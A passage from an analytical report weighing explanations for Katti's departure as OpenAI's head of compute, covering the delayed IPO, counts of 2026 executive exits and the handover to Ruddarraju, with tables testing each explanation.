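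A more specific problem for this explanation is that Katti was already running a new business at OpenAI, GPT-Infra, with the company's models and money behind it, and gave it up after three months. He may have wanted to own a larger share of what he built, or to work on something other than chip design. But if he had been happy at OpenAI, GPT-Infra would have given him a reason to stay a little longer.

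No venture had become public by early December, seven weeks after the announcement. This counts only slightly against the explanation, because founders often stay quiet while they raise money and Katti was due to remain an OpenAI employee for the first month.

### The planned listing

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration statement for an initial public offering (IPO), according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever* (2026). A confidential filing lets the US Securities and Exchange Commission review a company's accounts before competitors see them, but the company must publish the document at least 15 days before marketing the shares to investors.

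OpenAI has since delayed its public listing. It originally aimed for 2026, TechRadar reported. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round* reported that by September the chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out 2026, and OpenAI was in early talks with private investors instead. Brockman said on November 4 that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

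The most recent report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), published on December 1, is more precise but names no source. It says the listing is expected in the first half of 2027 and that investors showed less interest in the private funding round than OpenAI had hoped. The company therefore lowered its target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, and the valuation it wanted from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. By early November, it had reportedly raised $11 billion at the lower valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

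### Why a listing can hold executives or let them go

Executives at companies like OpenAI receive much of their pay in shares, which they typically earn over several years. Someone with a $40 million award spread evenly over four years gives up $30 million by leaving after one. Shares in a private company are also hard to sell, and a listing makes selling them much easier. So an executive who leaves shortly before a listing may give up a lot of money.

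Some observers concluded in August that the departures meant something was wrong. Channel Insider's *Pre-IPO Pressure Mounts as OpenAI Sees Second Senior Exit in Single Week* reported that Kevin McCormick, the founder of an unrelated AI start-up, called them "a huge red flag." McCormick gave no sign of having inside information.

The argument is weaker because OpenAI's staff have had another way to sell their shares, through buyouts the company arranged. Two former employees told Forlini that many people made about $10 million from these buyouts, including some who weren't in leadership positions. Someone who has already made that much has less reason to wait for the listing.

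A delayed listing further weakens the incentive to stay, and Altman ruled out a 2026 listing only weeks before Katti gave notice. If the listing is in spring 2027 and insiders must hold their shares for another six months, as is common, Katti would have had to wait about a year to sell freely, which is a long time for someone with an idea for a company. But his share terms are not public, and it is unclear whether he was eligible for a buyout, so this is only a possible motive.

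### Lightcap, Dresser and the dispute over the August departures

Lightcap was the longest-serving of the executives who left in August. He joined in 2018 and built OpenAI's first finance, legal and sales teams. In April 2026 he moved from chief operating officer to a role in special projects, and on August 11 he announced he was leaving.

Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, followed within days, after nine months at the company. OpenAI said she was leaving to "pursue other opportunities", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's second senior exit in days*. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reported that she had been covering for both Lightcap and Fidji Simo, Altman's deputy, who took medical leave and then stepped down in July. Dresser's replacement, Dali Rajic, came from the cybersecurity company Wiz.

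Critics said OpenAI was wearing its leaders out. TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026) cited critics and former employees who described a "pressure cooker" culture with rapid hiring and firing. Semafor's *More OpenAI executives exit* (2026) called the departures a "months-long leadership exodus". Hess saw Malone's exit as an example of an industry-wide problem, in which even companies that offer very high pay struggle to keep people. That explanation fits Katti best, since OpenAI had hired him away from Intel a year earlier.

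Brockman said the departures were not "actually that atypical", but that OpenAI drew so much attention that people examined every one. Outlook Business credits the interview to CNBC, while TechRadar credits it to The Wall Street Journal. Brockman had an obvious interest in reassuring investors, but his point about the attention was fair, since few companies' middle managers make international news when they resign.

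Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* offered another defense, attributing the changes more to strategy than to the "revolving door" of AI talent. One unnamed source said Brockman was building a team that could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Another called the departures a long-overdue removal of leaders who had performed badly. TechRadar presented Brockman's comments as a denial of the Axios account, but the two are compatible because Brockman was discussing how often people leave, while Axios was explaining why.

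Neither defense mentioned Katti, who was gaining responsibility at the time; Malone had begun reporting to him only weeks before. No published report seems to accuse Katti of performing badly, and the projects announced during his year would make that hard to argue. If OpenAI pushed him out, it must have changed its mind about him quickly.

### How many senior people have left

Business Insider counted 13 senior departures from OpenAI in 2026 as of August 21, according to TechRadar, which added Malone as the fourteenth. Katti held a higher rank than Malone, so by the same standard he would be at least the fifteenth. The Next Web counted seven since April, even though it included people OpenAI had replaced as well as those who left.

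*OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 智东西, counted more departures. By July 13 it had found at least 11 since April, plus two executives whose roles had changed. The departures of Lightcap, Dresser and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, all became known after that date. Adding them gives 14 in less than five months, more than Business Insider found in almost eight. The Chinese count includes project leaders, such as the three Stargate executives who left for Meta, and Business Insider's must leave out some of these people.

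The total depends mostly on how far down the hierarchy one counts. Press reports name at least 20 people who left during the year:

| Who counts as senior | People added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Company-wide chief officers | Simo, Lightcap, Dresser, Kate Rouch (marketing) | 4 |
| Also heads of products, research programs, safety, ethics and enterprise sales | Bill Peebles, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, Barret Zoph, Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam, Bakalar, Sandhini Agarwal, Joanne Jang | 13 |
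| Also leaders in compute | Heyde, Hoeschele, Hemani, Saharan, Malone, Katti | 19 |
| Also regional sales vice presidents | Kaylin Voss | 20 |

Even the first row is disputable, because Lightcap was no longer chief operating officer when he left. The 13 in the second row matches Business Insider's total, but probably by coincidence. The last row would surely be longer if reporters followed every vice president as closely as they followed Voss. She resigned a week after Dresser, her former boss, and had been at OpenAI for five months, according to The Information's *Key OpenAI Sales Executive Kaylin Voss Resigns*.

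Counts of departures also miss exits nobody has noticed. Bakalar left without a public announcement, and the news about Malone came out too late for Business Insider's list.

Whether the numbers are unusual depends on how many senior people OpenAI has, which it hasn't published. Thirteen departures by August 21 is a pace of about 20 a year. If OpenAI had 40 senior people, half would leave within a year, which would be alarming. If it had 150, about 14% would leave, and Brockman's description would be fair.

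At least 12 senior executives left OpenAI in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*. The pace in 2026 looks about 70% higher, but the comparison is rough because the two outlets may have counted departures differently. The 2025 departures came before OpenAI filed for a listing, and most of the company's 11 co-founders had left by spring 2026. The listing can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had trouble keeping leaders well before it prepared to go public.

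The people on these lists also left for different reasons. Fortune's *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives* (2026) reported that Simo and Rouch gave up their roles because of their health. The Next Web connected the April exits, including those of Peebles and Weil, to OpenAI's decision to close experimental projects such as the video app Sora. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site that appears to have translated a TechCrunch article, also attributed some departures to health and others to reorganization. These cases make the totals weaker evidence that OpenAI can't keep people it wants to keep.

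That evidence is strongest in the compute organization, which lost six senior people, including Katti, in less than a year. None of the five who left before him is known to have gone for health reasons, and three of them apparently went to a competitor together.

### From securing capacity to delivering it

No journalist or executive seems to have argued publicly that Katti left because OpenAI needed different skills. That explanation is a reasonable inference from the order of events and the two men's careers.

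Securing computing capacity involves a few dozen large decisions, and an executive has to convince suppliers, utilities and lenders that OpenAI will need the capacity and be able to pay for it. Delivering it involves thousands of small decisions about late transformers, faulty cables and the order in which contractors finish each building. An executive can be good at one of these jobs and poor at the other.

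OpenAI had made many of its large commitments by the fall. Bernstein estimates that the company's disclosed contracts will cost $614 billion through 2030, already slightly more than the lowest of OpenAI's spending targets. The Georgia and Ohio sites should get their first power in 2028, so engineers have about two years to prepare.

Ruddarraju's promotion in July, the division of Malone's job in August and the October handover each gave more authority to people who build and operate data centers.

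InternetUA found it unsurprising that a senior manager like Malone would leave after suddenly falling several levels in seniority. Katti may have experienced a milder loss of standing in July, when Ruddarraju became compute CTO. However, no report describes him as unhappy about this, and he had gained Stargate and GPT-Infra in the meantime.

The main evidence against the idea that the commercial work was mostly finished is that Ruddarraju expects to spend more of his time on it. The Georgia site still lacked financing when OpenAI announced it, and the company signed another large contract, with TensorWave, a month after the handover. Investors were also less eager to fund OpenAI that fall than it had expected, which made negotiations harder.

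OpenAI could more simply have kept Katti in charge of partnerships and let Ruddarraju run the engineering, as it had since July. The change in skills therefore explains why Ruddarraju was a natural successor better than it explains why the job became vacant.

In August, TechRadar and The Next Web described the opposite change, saying OpenAI was moving from construction to leasing. If they were right, OpenAI should have tried hard to keep Katti, because a company that mainly leases needs good negotiators, and perhaps it did. But with the Georgia project under way, it also needed builders.

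### Testing the explanations

The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| | New company | Trouble keeping people | Change in skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | Someone OpenAI had time to prepare, with any background | Whoever is available, possibly a temporary leader | Someone who has built or run large data centers |
| Advisory role | Real help with the handover, ending as the new company takes up his time | Mostly a courtesy, or a way to keep him from a competitor | Advice on contracts and partners |
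| Further exits | Few, except for people who join his company | More, in several teams and to several employers | Mainly negotiators; engineers stay or join |
| Project delays | None beyond the usual | More delays as experienced people leave | Delays before the change, fewer after it |

By early December, some of these expectations could be compared with events, though none of the results is decisive:

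| Observation | New company | Trouble keeping people | Change in skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a permanent successor at once | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Katti planned to stay on as an adviser | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No reported delay attributed to his exit | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Ruddarraju had run infrastructure at xAI | Neutral | Neutral | For |
| Ruddarraju expects more commercial work | Neutral | Neutral | Against |
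| Five compute leaders had left earlier in the year | Neutral | For | Neutral |
| The business leaders under Katti keep their jobs | Neutral | Slightly against | Slightly against |
| Katti says he will build something new | For | Neutral | Neutral |
| No venture is publicly known | Slightly against | Neutral | Neutral |

Katti's advisory role doesn't help to choose between the explanations, although it suggests a friendly departure. Simo also became an adviser after leaving for health reasons, so OpenAI evidently offers such roles to people in different situations. If OpenAI had failed to keep Katti, it would have even more reason to want his advice, and if it had chosen to replace him with an engineer, it would want his help with its partners.

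We can't infer much from OpenAI's quick choice of a successor either. Ruddarraju already worked there, so the company could have promoted him within a day even if Katti's resignation had come as a surprise. A temporary appointment would have been a sign of trouble keeping people, since a company might need one if it lost its head of compute without warning.

Ruddarraju's background is better evidence of a change in the skills required, though not strong evidence. It fits that change exactly, but he was also the most senior person available in the organization, so OpenAI would probably have chosen him under any of the explanations. His selection would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had passed over an experienced negotiator to appoint him.

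It is too early to learn anything from construction delays. The largest new sites are still years from opening, and OpenAI might not disclose a delay of several months until much later. TensorWave's first capacity is due sooner, in the first half of 2027, but if it is late, the most likely cause is how fast TensorWave has to grow, rather than Katti's departure.

The new company is the best-supported explanation of Katti's own motive, because he gave that reason himself and it fits his career. The other explanations could also be true. A delayed listing may have reduced the financial cost of leaving, and Ruddarraju's promotion may have made it easier for OpenAI to let Katti go.

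The clearest evidence could come from where the next people to leave the compute organization go. If a few of Katti's former colleagues join his company, that would support his account, although OpenAI would still have lost them. If engineers and negotiators leave for several competitors, OpenAI's trouble keeping people would look like the larger cause. Voss resigned a week after her former boss, but others may take much longer if they wait for a new company to raise money or for a listing in 2027.
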